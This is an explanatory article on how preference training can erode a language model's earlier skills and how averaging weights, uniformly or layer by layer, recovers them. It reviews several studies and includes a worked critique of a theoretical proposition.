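# Averaging Layers at Different Ratios to Keep a Language Model's Skills After Preference Training

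## What does preference training cost, and what does averaging weights give back?

Preference training, which teaches a language model to give the answers people prefer, makes the model more helpful and less likely to produce harmful text. It can also make the model worse at things it did well before, such as translating French or answering questions about a passage. Averaging the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, from before and after this training can recover lost skills. The simplest version uses one mixing ratio for the whole network. Layer-wise versions use different ratios for different parts of the network, or swap whole parts.

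Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers that share one design but have different weights. Text enters at the bottom as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which the model converts into lists of numbers. Each layer changes those lists a little and passes them up. Within each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network reworks the information at each position. After the top layer, a last step converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. Layers near the input are called "lower" and those near the output "upper".

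### From pretrained model to aligned model

Developers usually build a chat model in stages. They first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces the pretrained model. Instruction tuning then trains it further on example requests and answers, producing what is called the starting model here. Preference training turns the starting model into the aligned model. θ0 stands for all the weights of the starting model and θ for all the weights of the aligned model.

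In preference training, people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and the language model learns to produce answers like the preferred ones. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) first needs a preference model, a second network trained on those judgments to give any answer a score, called the reward. The language model then generates answers, and PPO adjusts its weights to make high-reward answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no preference model. It takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, measured against the starting model's probabilities. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, a cruder method, the language model generates a batch of answers to each prompt, the preference model picks the best, and the language model trains on those answers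 as ordinary examples. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) still lists DPO and rejection sampling among alignment training methods, alongside reinforcement learning on answers whose correctness a program can check.

The alignment tax is the loss of earlier skills when a model is aligned. Its size depends on the baseline. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, subtract the aligned model's test score from the starting model's. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older umbrella name for preference training.) *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts it from the pretrained model's score instead, so that instruction tuning counts too. The two definitions can give opposite signs. If a model scores 60 after pretraining, 66 after instruction tuning and 62 after preference training,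 the first gives a tax of 4 points and the second a gain of 2 points. Here, the tax means the drop from the starting model unless another baseline is stated.

### Averaging the weights

Uniform averaging takes every weight in the network and computes

(1 − α)θ0 + αθ

where α, the mixing ratio, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the formula returns the starting model and at 1 the aligned model. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the starting model and 0.80 in the aligned model. With α = 0.4 the averaged weight is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.62. The same arithmetic also reads θ0 + α(θ − θ0): begin with the old weights and add 40 percent of the change that preference training made. That change, θ − θ0, is the update, which the literature on merging models also calls a task vector. So uniform averaging keeps the direction of the update and shrinks its size. The result is one model of the original size, and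 nobody has to train anything further.

Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a useless network, even if both learned the same task. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), attributes much of this failure to the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer doesn't change what the network computes, as long as their outgoing connections are rearranged to match. A layer with d neurons has d! such orderings (d × (d − 1) × … × 1), and training from a random start produces an arbitrary one. Neuron 1 might respond to dates in one network and to French verbs in the other, and the average of the two would do neither job properly. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model mostly avoid this problem, because pretraining has already set the order and fine-tuning largely preserves it.

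Researchers can check whether mixing two models' weights raises the loss (prediction error) by measuring the loss barrier. They find the highest loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights and subtract the average loss of the two endpoints. A barrier near zero means that no mixture along the line has a much higher loss than that average. Crisostomi recounts earlier experiments in which two copies of a vision model, trained separately after brief shared training, had almost no barrier between them. This makes averaging plausible for a starting model and the aligned model trained from it, but it doesn't show how well the mixtures perform compared with other remedies.

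A method's trade-off curve, or Pareto front, shows the best score on an older skill that the method reaches at each level of reward. If we plot each mixture's reward on the horizontal axis and its skill score on the vertical axis, the mixtures trace a path from the starting model (low reward, high skill) to the aligned model (high reward, lower skill) as the aligned model's share, α, rises from 0 to 1. Other remedies trace their own paths as their settings change. If averaging scores 16 on reading at a reward of 6.5 and another method scores 14 at the same reward (the numbers are invented), averaging has the better curve at that point. Comparing whole curves matters because any method can prevent the loss of older skills by barely training the model.

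### The OpenLLaMA-3B experiments

Lin and colleagues drew such curves for a range of remedies. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, which has three billion weights and 26 layers, because it takes little compute to train and its pretraining data are public. They instruction-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, then ran preference training on a public dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of the work used rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and was then trained on the best answer to each prompt. They repeated parts of the study with PPO and DPO.

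Lin, Lin and colleagues (EMNLP 2024) tested the older skills with common-sense and exam-style questions (the ARC, RACE and PIQA benchmarks), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP, scored by F1, the word overlap with the correct answer) and French-to-English translation (scored by BLEU, the overlap with a human translation). As reward rose over the training rounds, reading and translation kept falling, while common sense first improved and then declined. The damage was very uneven. In their main comparison, the translation axis ran from 5 to 30 BLEU, but the common-sense axis covered only 53.8 to 55.2 percent, so the remedies differed by little more than a point on common sense.

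The rival remedies all try to keep the aligned model near the starting model in some way:

- Early stopping ends the training after two, four, six or eight of the ten rounds.
- Weight penalties charge the model for moving its weights away from θ0.
- LoRA restricts the update to a small family of simple (low-rank) changes to each weight matrix.
- Distillation penalizes outputs that differ from the starting model's outputs.

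All of them reduced the tax, but they also lowered reward. Uniform averaging had a better trade-off curve than nearly all of them. With PPO, Lin and colleagues also tried three strengths of the usual KL penalty, which discourages drifting from the starting model's answers, and averaging again gave a better trade-off. Averaging is also convenient because the whole curve can be produced from one finished training run, whereas each new penalty strength requires a new run.

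Replay, the only competing method that used extra information, mixes pretraining text into preference training so that the model keeps training on its old skills. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as they had alignment data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. They suspect that even this much text is too small a sample of the pretraining data to cover every skill. That seems plausible, though they didn't test it by choosing the replayed text more carefully.

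These results are now dated. OpenLLaMA-3B was small even for its day, and its reading scores were only about 11 to 18 out of 100, so a model that reads well might not lose and regain skill in the same way. Lin and colleagues also scored these models with their own preference model, so "reward" in the comparison means the score that model gave. The ranking of remedies is good evidence for the setting in which they measured it, but it doesn't show how much skill a newer model would lose.

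### The tax in newer models

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train two newer, already instruction-tuned models on the same kind of helpfulness and harmlessness data. They averaged each model's scores on five tests covering general knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and math. After training on the full harmlessness data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average fell from 76.86 to 71.44, while that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size, fell only from 81.52 to 80.03. So the same data and method can lower one model's average more than three times as much as another's.

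The amount and choice of data matter too. Kim and colleagues measured alignment by how often a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Training on the full data raised Llama's alignment by 8.67 points and lowered its general skill by 5.42. Training on a random 5 percent raised alignment by 7.00 points and lowered general skill by 1.08, about four fifths of the gain with one fifth of the loss. When they instead chose the 5 percent by avoiding pairs where the starting model already strongly favored one answer and pairs whose answers differed greatly in length, the gain rose to 10.82 points and the loss fell to 0.93. Better data might therefore prevent some of the loss that averaging repairs, but Kim and colleagues compared their method with other ways of selecting data, not with averaging.

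An average over five tests can also hide a collapse in one skill. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with a variant of DPO on synthetic preferences about financial filings, repeated the run with eight random seeds, and tested three narrow tasks. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting fields from a passage and by 3.52 points at writing a structured command for a software tool. On routing, in which the model must reply with exactly one of five labels, it fell from 93.75 to 63.59 percent. Yuan suspects a conflict of formats, because most of the preference pairs rewarded long analytical answers and routing requires the shortest possible reply. With three tasks and one small model, that remains a guess. Strict scoring can also exaggerate a loss. Partway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to fall to about 62 percent under strict matching, but it was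 about 99 percent once Yuan accepted "1" and "Item 1" as the same answer.

A model can lose calibration as well as accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence, about 70 percent are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Expected calibration error measures the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, with 0 as the ideal. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven pretrained models with their officially released chat versions on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. Accuracy rose in some and fell in others, but calibration got much worse in all seven. For Gemma-3-27B, accuracy fell from 49.4 to 47.8 percent and calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.48. On a set of difficult science questions, average confidence rose from around 40 percent in the pretrained models to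 over 90 percent in the chat versions, without a matching rise in accuracy.

Averaging the weights recovered part of what preference training lost, and sometimes more than expected. A Llama-3.1-8B mixture with a 0.7 share of the chat model scored 33.0 percent on the science questions, above both the pretrained model (31.5) and the chat model (29.1). Its calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the chat model. For the two largest Gemma models, the best mixture beat the chat version by more than 4 points on MMLU-Pro. Hu and colleagues mostly mixed the weights along an arc instead of a straight line, but straight-line averaging also produced mixtures that did better than a simple trade-off between the pretrained and chat models.

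These gains don't carry over directly to averaging θ0 and θ. Hu and colleagues mixed the chat model with the pretrained model, so their numbers reflect both instruction tuning and preference training, and we can't tell from them how much of the lost calibration is due to preference training alone. Mixing in more of the pretrained weights also increased toxicity.

### Why one ratio may be too few

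A single α shrinks the update by the same fraction in every layer, but the update's balance of benefit and harm may differ between layers. Older research on neural networks found that lower layers learn simple, general features and upper layers learn more specialized ones. Lin and colleagues apply this idea to language models, reasoning that a better representation of words in the lower layers should help with both translation and pleasing a user, while tasks have less in common in the upper layers. When they averaged only the lower, middle or upper layers, they got clearly different trade-off curves. This led them to Heterogeneous Model Averaging, which learns a ratio for each block of layers. Hu and colleagues, who used one ratio throughout, say they did not try separate ratios per layer.

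The update can also be very uneven across layers. In Yuan's runs, preference training changed only 8 of the model's 32 layers. In the other 24, θ equals θ0, so the mixing ratio has no effect. Full training spreads the changes more widely, but the changes that raise reward may not be in the same layers as those that damage older skills. If they are in different layers, a single ratio low enough to undo the damage in some layers also undoes useful changes in others.

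## What happens when only the lower, middle or upper layers are averaged?

To find out whether the layers differ, Lin and colleagues divided the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B into a lower block (1–8), a middle block (9–17) and an upper block (18–26). In each test they averaged one block with the same block of the starting model and left the other two as they were after preference training.

### One block at a time

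When the lower block is the one being averaged, the weights are

layers 1–8: (1 − α)θ0 + αθ

layers 9–26: θ

In the earlier example, preference training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.80. With α = 0.4, that weight becomes 0.62 if it is in layer 5 but stays at 0.80 if it is in layer 20.

The three trade-off curves all start at the aligned model, where α = 1. At α = 0, each curve ends at a different hybrid, with starting weights in one block and aligned weights in the other two. Each curve therefore shows the effect of undoing the update in one block while keeping it in the others.

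Averaging the lower block improved both the older skills and the reward, which Lin and colleagues call "magical". Averaging the middle or upper block gave clearly different trade-offs. They plot these results as curves without stating values, so the direction of the effect is much better documented than its size.

The rise in reward is more surprising than the recovery of old skills, because preference training had already pushed the model toward a high reward and the restored weights came from a lower-reward model. This can only happen if training stopped short of the best reward available nearby, which was possible with the methods used. Rejection sampling and DPO never adjust the weights to raise the reward directly. PPO does, but Lin and colleagues had trouble keeping it stable. Their models would suddenly refuse to answer or leave sentences unfinished, so they restarted collapsed runs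 from a point three iterations earlier and kept the best models from three random seeds. Some of the changes to the lower layers may have done nothing for reward, but this is an inference from how the training worked, and the block experiment doesn't test it.

Lin and colleagues report the gain from averaging the lower block in models trained with rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. They also averaged blocks of Zephyr-7B-β, a larger public model that other developers had trained with DPO, and scored its answers with PairRM, a public preference model, instead of their own. They describe the trends as similar but again give no figures. The similarity makes it less likely that the result was specific to one small model or one preference model.

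Blocks of eight or nine layers are too coarse to show which layers produce the benefit. It could come from one or two layers inside the lower block, and there is no evidence that it stops exactly at layer 8. Each curve also shows the effect of averaging one block while the others keep their aligned weights. Because layers work on each other's output, the three separate effects wouldn't necessarily add up to the effect of averaging all three blocks at once.

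### Preference training in only a few layers

If undoing changes in the lower layers doesn't reduce reward, we might guess that preference training depends mainly on changes to the upper layers, but in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) report results that seem to contradict this. They instruction-tuned two pretrained Llama models and then ran DPO with nearly all layers frozen, so that training could change only the top layer, the top three, the bottom layer or the bottom three.

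The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Layers that DPO could change | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.83 | 3.06 |
| Top layer | 3.52 | 4.03 |
| Top three layers | 1.85 | 4.05 |
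| Bottom layer | 9.49 | 14.94 |
| Bottom three layers | 9.24 | 16.38 |
| All layers | 11.44 | 20.16 |

In the 8B model, training only the bottom layer produced about 70 percent of the gain from training all layers, while training only the top layer produced about 6 percent. The gap was smaller but still large on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts. The model's score there rose from 3.6 percent to 10.4 percent with the top three layers trained and to 25.3 percent with the bottom three, compared with 26.2 percent for full training.

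Position alone gives the bottom layer an advantage, because its changes pass through every layer above it, and those frozen layers can build on them. The top layer can only adjust a result that the rest of the network has already computed. So the experiment shows that a small change low in the stack is enough to steer the whole model, but not that training puts most of the behavior there when all the layers are trained.

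The test was also a little unfair to the top layers. Zhu and colleagues ran it at one learning rate (the size of each training step) and one DPO strength. For full training, they tried several settings and chose a learning rate one tenth as large for the 8B model. The larger rate may have damaged the top layers. On MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation test scored out of 10, the 8B model scored 5.67 after top-layer training, while the starting model averaged 6.71. Training that had no effect would have left the score about the same. A gentler setting might narrow the gap between top and bottom, but the gap is large.

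Zhu and colleagues then built a method on this result. They put a copy of the first layer in front of the original stack, set the copy's output weights to zero so that at first it passed its input through unchanged, and trained only this new layer. After tuning the settings, they got 20.45 percent on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B Llama model, slightly above full DPO. Qwen2.5-7B reached 25.74 percent, compared with 25.20 for full DPO.

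This method also shows that changes at the very bottom can cause an alignment tax. With the new layer switched on and the original layers unchanged, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 82.22 to 72.71 percent, and its general-knowledge score fell by about one point. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.6 points on the same math test, so the damage isn't inevitable. But the Qwen result fits the block experiment in one respect, because if changes to low layers can weaken a model's skills, undoing some of those changes could plausibly restore them.

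Freezing layers gives a different kind of evidence, because it tests whether training still works when those layers can't change. Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024) did this for instruction tuning, not preference training, in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*. They worked with individual weight matrices, of which Llama 2-7B has 225, rather than whole transformer layers. After training a model, they learned a mask that kept the update in some matrices and erased it in others to minimize loss on the training data. The mask is in effect a mixing ratio for each matrix, pushed toward 0 or 1.

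The masks for three quite different instruction datasets selected much the same matrices. Shi and colleagues called the top-scoring 75 percent important and measured the overlap between two such sets by dividing the number of matrices in both by the number in either. The overlap was around 0.9, which overstates the agreement because two random sets of this size would already overlap by about 0.6. Between Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B, the overlap was only 0.70. The important matrices therefore seem to depend much more on the model than on the data, which is a problem for any rule that assigns the same ratios by depth to every model.

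They also retrained Llama 2-7B with part of the network frozen. Freezing the first matrices lowered its MT-Bench score from 3.98 to 3.71, while freezing the same number at the end barely changed it, at 3.99. Freezing the matrices that the mask ranked lowest raised it to 4.15. The drop from freezing the first matrices is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' view that training benefits from updating the bottom of the network, but the evidence is weak. In another comparison with the same setup, Shi and colleagues report 4.33 for the model that scored 4.15 here, so scores can differ by 0.18 between comparisons. The drop from freezing the first matrices was 0.27, which is not much larger.

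### Where full training leaves its changes

These experiments restrict what training can do. We can also study models whose developers let every layer change, most directly by comparing their weights before and after training.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, made this comparison for public models trained with DPO, PPO and several related methods, and found that most weights had not measurably changed. In the 8B version of Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model, 81.4 percent of the weights were the same before and after DPO, while supervised training left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. In the two models they examined layer by layer, one of them trained with DPO, nearly every layer had a similar share of changed weights. The exception was the small normalization layers, which keep the numbers in a steady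 range and hardly changed. Lin and colleagues averaged only the large weight matrices, but leaving out the normalization layers should therefore have made little difference.

The high share of unchanged weights is partly due to rounding. Developers usually store these models in a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so very small changes disappear when they save the file. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) showed how much rounding can matter by repeating the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, at higher precision. After rounding to 16 bits, about 48 percent of the weights were identical to those of the starting model, almost exactly the share in the developers' own release. The changes may therefore be more widespread than a count of altered weights suggests, which would strengthen the case that full preference training affects all the layers.

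A count also doesn't show which changes affect the output. Shiromani compared real updates with random ones of the same size, measuring how much each shifted the model's next-token probabilities. The ratio of the two shifts, which Shiromani calls leverage, was about 5 for supervised training. For DPO, it was 378 in Zephyr-7B and 22,570 in Tülu 3. DPO moved the weights by only about 0.01% to 0.1% of their overall size, but in directions that strongly affect the output.

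One of Shiromani's comparisons tests whether DPO is so effective because it concentrates its changes in a few influential layers. It gives every weight matrix a random change exactly as large as the one DPO gave it. These random changes came nowhere near matching DPO's effect. In the main set of models, the average leverage of the DPO updates was 4,088 against these matched changes and 3,632 against changes spread evenly over all the weights. Nearly all of the effect comes from the direction of the changes within the matrices, so a chart of how far each layer moved is a poor guide to where preference training has its effect.

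### Looking at activations instead of weights

Another approach is to study a model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer passes to the next, instead of its weights. In activation patching, a researcher runs the same text through two versions of a model, copies the activations at one layer from the first version into the second, and then runs the second version's remaining layers. If the second version's output moves toward the first's, the copied activations contained information that affects the behavior.

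In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations from the Instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B into the pretrained version, using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, Chaudhury measured the log probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Copying the activations widened this margin, most strongly in the middle of the model's 16 layers. Copying random noise or the model's own activations did almost nothing.

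Chaudhury also fitted a regression to predict the size of the patching effect from how far apart the two models' activations were at each layer. The regression used LASSO, which sets most coefficients to zero and keeps only the most useful predictors, and it kept only layer 8 (counting from 0). Two things weaken this as evidence for layer 8 in particular. First, activations at neighboring layers are closely related, because each layer adds only a little to what it receives, and LASSO tends to choose somewhat arbitrarily among related predictors. Second, the coefficient was negative (−0.18). Taken at face value, this means that pairs on which the models differed more at layer 8 had a smaller patching effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this difference carries the preferred behavior.

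The activations at layer 8 depend on all the layers below, so even a clean peak there wouldn't mean that the important weight changes are in layer 8. If tuning changed the weights in layers 2, 5 and 7, a patch at layer 8 would carry over the effects of all three changes. By the same reasoning, a patch near the top should carry over almost everything the tuned model computed, so the small effect that Chaudhury reports for late layers is puzzling.

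The choice of models limits the result further. Chaudhury compared a pretrained model with a released Instruct model, rather than a starting model with the aligned model trained from it, so the difference between them includes instruction tuning. Chaudhury's description of the Instruct model mentions only supervised fine-tuning, although a chart of the results labels it DPO. The study used one pair of small models and 80 examples, so it supports only the modest claim that somewhere around the middle of this network, the tuned model's activations carry information that favors preferred answers.

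*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also points to the middle layers, identifying a short run of them that is crucial for telling malicious requests from ordinary ones. But refusing harmful requests is only one part of what preference training teaches, and a model can use its middle layers to recognize such requests even if training changed weights throughout the network.

### Creating a behavior, storing it and undoing it

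The results point to different layers because the experiments test different things. DPO works well when it can change only the bottom layer, which shows where training can create a behavior. Patching tests where full training actually puts the behavior, and it points to the middle. Lin and colleagues tested which weight changes we can undo without losing the behavior, and they could undo part of the training in the lower block without losing reward.

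Bottom-only training shows that changing the bottom layers can be enough, but not that it is necessary, since a model with every layer free to change may get the same behavior some other way. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, came closer to testing both. They studied models that read images as well as text, whose developers had trained them first with supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They split the layers into early, middle and late thirds and ran several tests on them.

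The weights had changed most in the middle third of the layers. When Li and colleagues copied layers from the reinforcement-trained model into the earlier supervised one, the middle and late layers transferred the gains, mainly in reasoning and in connecting the image to the reasoning. They also repeated the reinforcement learning with one third of the layers frozen. Freezing the middle or late third removed most of the gains, but freezing the early third had a much weaker effect. Reinforcement learning could evidently produce most of the gains without changing the early layers.

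This conflicts less with the bottom-only result than it seems to, because training with the early third frozen could still change the other two thirds of the layers. Zhu and colleagues' top-only runs trained at most three layers, and they didn't test the middle. A model may be able to learn a behavior through one layer at the bottom, or through many layers in the middle and above, but not through two or three at the top.

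Li and colleagues' freezing result also fits the block experiment. If training barely needs to change the early layers, undoing some of its changes there should do little harm. The comparison is loose because the models, rewards and skills were all different, and because freezing layers is not the same as undoing their changes. When the early layers are frozen from the start, training adapts the later layers to them, whereas restoring old weights afterward gives the later layers input they were not trained on. So the absence of harm in Lin and colleagues' test is a stronger finding than the freezing result alone would lead us to expect.

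Patching, too, is better at adding the tuned behavior than at removing it. Chaudhury found that copying the tuned model's activations into the pretrained model was enough to shift it, but copying pretrained activations into a single layer of the tuned model changed little, so a behavior can show up clearly at one layer without depending on that layer alone. The layers above the patch, which tuning had also changed, may have made up for the lost activations.

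A toy model with two weights shows how the lower layers could be both the best place to create a behavior and the best place to undo some of the training. Let *a* stand for the lower layers and *b* for the upper ones, both equal to 1 in the starting model. Suppose that reward is highest when *a* × *b* = 1.21, that translation is best when *a* = 1, and that *b* can't go above 1.1. Training only *b* raises the product to just 1.10, while training only *a* can raise it to 1.21. Suppose that training both weights gives *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1.1. The product is then 1.32, which is too high. Moving *a* halfway back to its starting value gives 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, so reward and translation both improve. Moving *b* halfway back gives 1.2 × 1.05 = 1.26, which improves reward somewhat but leaves translation unchanged.

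The example uses invented numbers and assumes the overshoot, and real layers do far more than multiply. But it shows why locating a behavior in certain layers doesn't tell us what mixing ratio to use there. In the toy model, *a* is the more powerful of the two weights, but leaving it unchanged for that reason would rule out the only change that improves both scores.

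## Why might averaging the lower layers help both skill and reward?

In the two-weight model, moving the lower weight back raises reward because training had pushed it too far. Lin and colleagues explain their block experiment differently. They think the starting model and the aligned model rely on partly different features, which are patterns in the input that help a network reach its answer. An averaged model can use both sets, so a feature that misleads one of the two models has less influence on the result. The researchers expect averaging to help most in the lower layers, where they think quite different tasks need similar features.

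The theory comes from image classification. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) asked why averaging two image classifiers improves reliability on pictures unlike those they were trained on, in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. Yong Lin is the first author of both that paper and the one on averaging language model layers.

### How different mistakes cancel

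Their illustration has three classes: dogs, cows and camels. In the training pictures, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model learns to use the animal's shape and the background, and another learns to use its shape and its fur. Both do well on pictures like these. Given a picture of a brown dog on grass, the first model scores dog 0.4, cow 0.6 and camel 0 because of the grass. The second scores dog 0.4, cow 0 and camel 0.6 because of the brown fur. Each model alone picks the wrong animal, but averaging their scores gives dog 0.4, cow 0.3 and camel 0.3, so dog correctly ranks first.

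Shape is a reliable feature here because it goes with the right answer everywhere. Background and fur are "spurious" features, which go with the right answer in the training pictures but may not elsewhere. Many earlier papers tried to make models ignore spurious features. Lin, Tan and colleagues argue that a model that uses many different spurious features can be safer than one that uses a few, because many features would have to point to the same wrong answer to outweigh the rest.

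They found cases like the brown dog in real models. WiSE-FT averages the weights of a pretrained image model with those of its fine-tuned version. The pretrained model was CLIP, which had learned from captioned pictures, and it was fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. On five variants of ImageNet, including sketches, artworks and objects in odd poses, mean accuracy was 58.1 percent for CLIP, 53.8 for the fine-tuned model and 63.0 for the averaged model. The averaged model was right on many pictures that both original models got wrong. It was the only one wrong on about 0.5 percent of pictures in every dataset. Lin, Tan and colleagues used this share as an estimate of answers that flip by chance. They subtracted it from the share that only the averaged model got right, and a clear surplus remained.

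A more controlled test used pictures of digits with 32 colored patches. In training, the color of every patch always matched the digit. In testing, each patch independently took a random color with probability p. Two small networks with different random starts relied on different patches. At p = 0.7, they scored 71.1 and 71.8 percent, and averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 78.6 percent. At p = 0.8, one network scored 49.3 percent, and averaging the outputs of 16 networks raised accuracy to 64.9 percent. But when all 32 patches in a picture had the same color, leaving only one spurious feature to learn, averaging did not improve accuracy.

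This is good evidence that diversity causes the gain, at least for small networks on artificial data. But in this test Lin, Tan and colleagues averaged the networks' outputs, not their weights, because they had no pretrained model to start both networks from.

### A model of voting features

The theory behind these experiments treats each feature as a vote for one class. With probability 1 − p the vote is for the right class. With probability p the feature fails and the vote goes to a class chosen at random, which may still be the right one. A model uses n features and outputs the class with the most votes. Two models use n features each and share n_o of them.

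Formally, each model consists of a selector and a classifier. The selector is a list of zeros and ones that marks which features the model uses, and the classifier turns those features into a score for each class. Each feature has a separate direction for each class, and all these directions are at right angles to one another. After training on data where no feature fails, the classifier gives equal weight to every selected feature, so a class's score is the number of selected features that indicate it, apart from a little noise.

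With two classes, we can work out the accuracy by hand. A vote adds 1 to the total if it is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong. Its mean is 1 − p and its variance is p(2 − p). The total of n independent votes therefore has mean n(1 − p) and variance np(2 − p), and the model is right when the total is above zero. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and

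F_p(x) = Φ(x / √(p(2 − p)))

then the model's accuracy is approximately F_p((1 − p)√n). With more classes, F_p takes a more complicated form but still rises with x.

If p = 0.9 and n = 20, each feature is right only 55 percent of the time, but a model that combines 20 of them is right about 67.3 percent of the time. If two such models have no features in common, pooling all 40 votes raises accuracy to 73.7 percent.

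### Proposition 5.1

Lin and colleagues extend this model from one task to two. Model *a* handles task *a*, and model *b* handles task *b*. They measure the benefit of averaging, ξ, by subtracting each model's accuracy on its own task from the averaged model's accuracy on that task, then taking the mean of the two differences. They compare tasks with exactly the same labels, for which they write the benefit as ξ(1), and tasks with no labels in common, for which they write ξ(2). Proposition 5.1 states that

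ξ(1) − ξ(2) = F_p( √2(1 − p)n / √(n + n_o) ) − F_p( (1 − p)√n ) ≥ 0

with equality when n_o = n.

According to the proof, ξ(2) is zero. Model *b* never learned the classes of task *a*, so its classifier gives them no weight and adds nothing to their scores. Averaging then shrinks all of model *a*'s scores by the same factor, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. The same holds for task *b*. The right-hand side of the formula is therefore the whole gain when the tasks have the same labels.

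Averaging should help most when the tasks have the same labels but the models use different features, as when both models recognize dogs, one by shape and the other by texture. It should help less when one model recognizes dogs and the other cats, both by shape. In the two-class example, the printed formula gives a gain of 6.4 percentage points when the models share no features, 2.5 points when they share 10 of their 20, and none when they share all 20.

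### Which kind of averaging does the formula describe?

The formal definition in the appendix averages the weights of the two selectors and, separately, those of the two classifiers. A feature that only one model uses then has weight ½ in both the selector and the classifier, which multiply to ¼. A feature that both models use has weight 1 in each, so shared features count four times as much as unshared ones. If we average the two models' outputs instead, an unshared feature counts ½ and a shared one counts 1, so shared features count only twice as much.

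These weights determine the accuracy. There are 2(n − n_o) unshared features and n_o shared ones. The mean of the vote total depends on the sum of their weights, and its variance on the sum of the squared weights. If we average outputs, with weights in the ratio 1 to 2, the weights add up to 2n and their squares to 2(n + n_o). Dividing the first by the square root of the second and multiplying by 1 − p gives

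√2(1 − p)n / √(n + n_o)

which is the expression in Proposition 5.1. If we average weights, with the ratio 1 to 4, the sums are 2(n + n_o) and 2(n + 7n_o), and the result is

√2(1 − p)(n + n_o) / √(n + 7n_o)

Lin, Tan and colleagues have separate propositions for weight averaging and output averaging. If the reliable features are removed from their propositions and both models have the same number of features, the results are exactly these two expressions. The proof of Proposition 5.1 cites their result for output averaging, but the definition just before it describes weight averaging, so the printed formula appears to be for the wrong kind of averaging.

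The proof that ξ(2) is zero has a related gap because it leaves out a term for features the models share. The averaged selector gives these features twice the weight of the others, even when the tasks have no labels in common. With the term included, accuracy on each task becomes F_p((1 − p)(n + n_o) / √(n + 3n_o)), which is slightly below the original model's accuracy unless the models share all their features or none.

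The table gives the gain in percentage points for two classes, p = 0.9 and n = 20, calculated from the printed definitions.

| Shared features (of 20) | Same labels, averaging outputs (printed formula) | Same labels, averaging weights | No labels in common, averaging weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 15 | 1.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

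Weight averaging helps only when the models share fewer than half their features, and it does slight harm when they share between half and all of them. Giving a few shared features four times the weight makes the vote depend too much on them, so the extra features no longer help. The inequality in Proposition 5.1 still holds after the correction, because averaging does at least as well for tasks with the same labels as for tasks with none in common. But with 10 shared features, averaging gives no gain in the first case and loses 0.8 points in the second, so the inequality is a much weaker argument for averaging.

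The result changes again with reliable features, which Lin, Tan and colleagues included but the two-task version leaves out. Suppose both models in the example also use one feature that never fails. Each model alone is then right 75.0 percent of the time. If they share none of their 20 weak features, averaging their outputs raises this to 83.0 percent and averaging their weights raises it to 89.8 percent, because the fourfold weight now goes to the feature that never fails. If they share 10 weak features, averaging weights still gives 77.3 percent, a gain of 2.3 points, compared with no gain without the reliable feature.

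Lin, Tan and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why weight averaging often beats output averaging on unfamiliar pictures. In their experiments, weight averaging was better on the ImageNet variants, for which CLIP and its fine-tuned version had presumably both learned reliable features. It was no better on unrelated collections of places, cars, textures and food, for which fine-tuning on ImageNet probably taught few relevant features. They acknowledge that they couldn't measure how many features of either kind the models shared.

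### When one model is too confident

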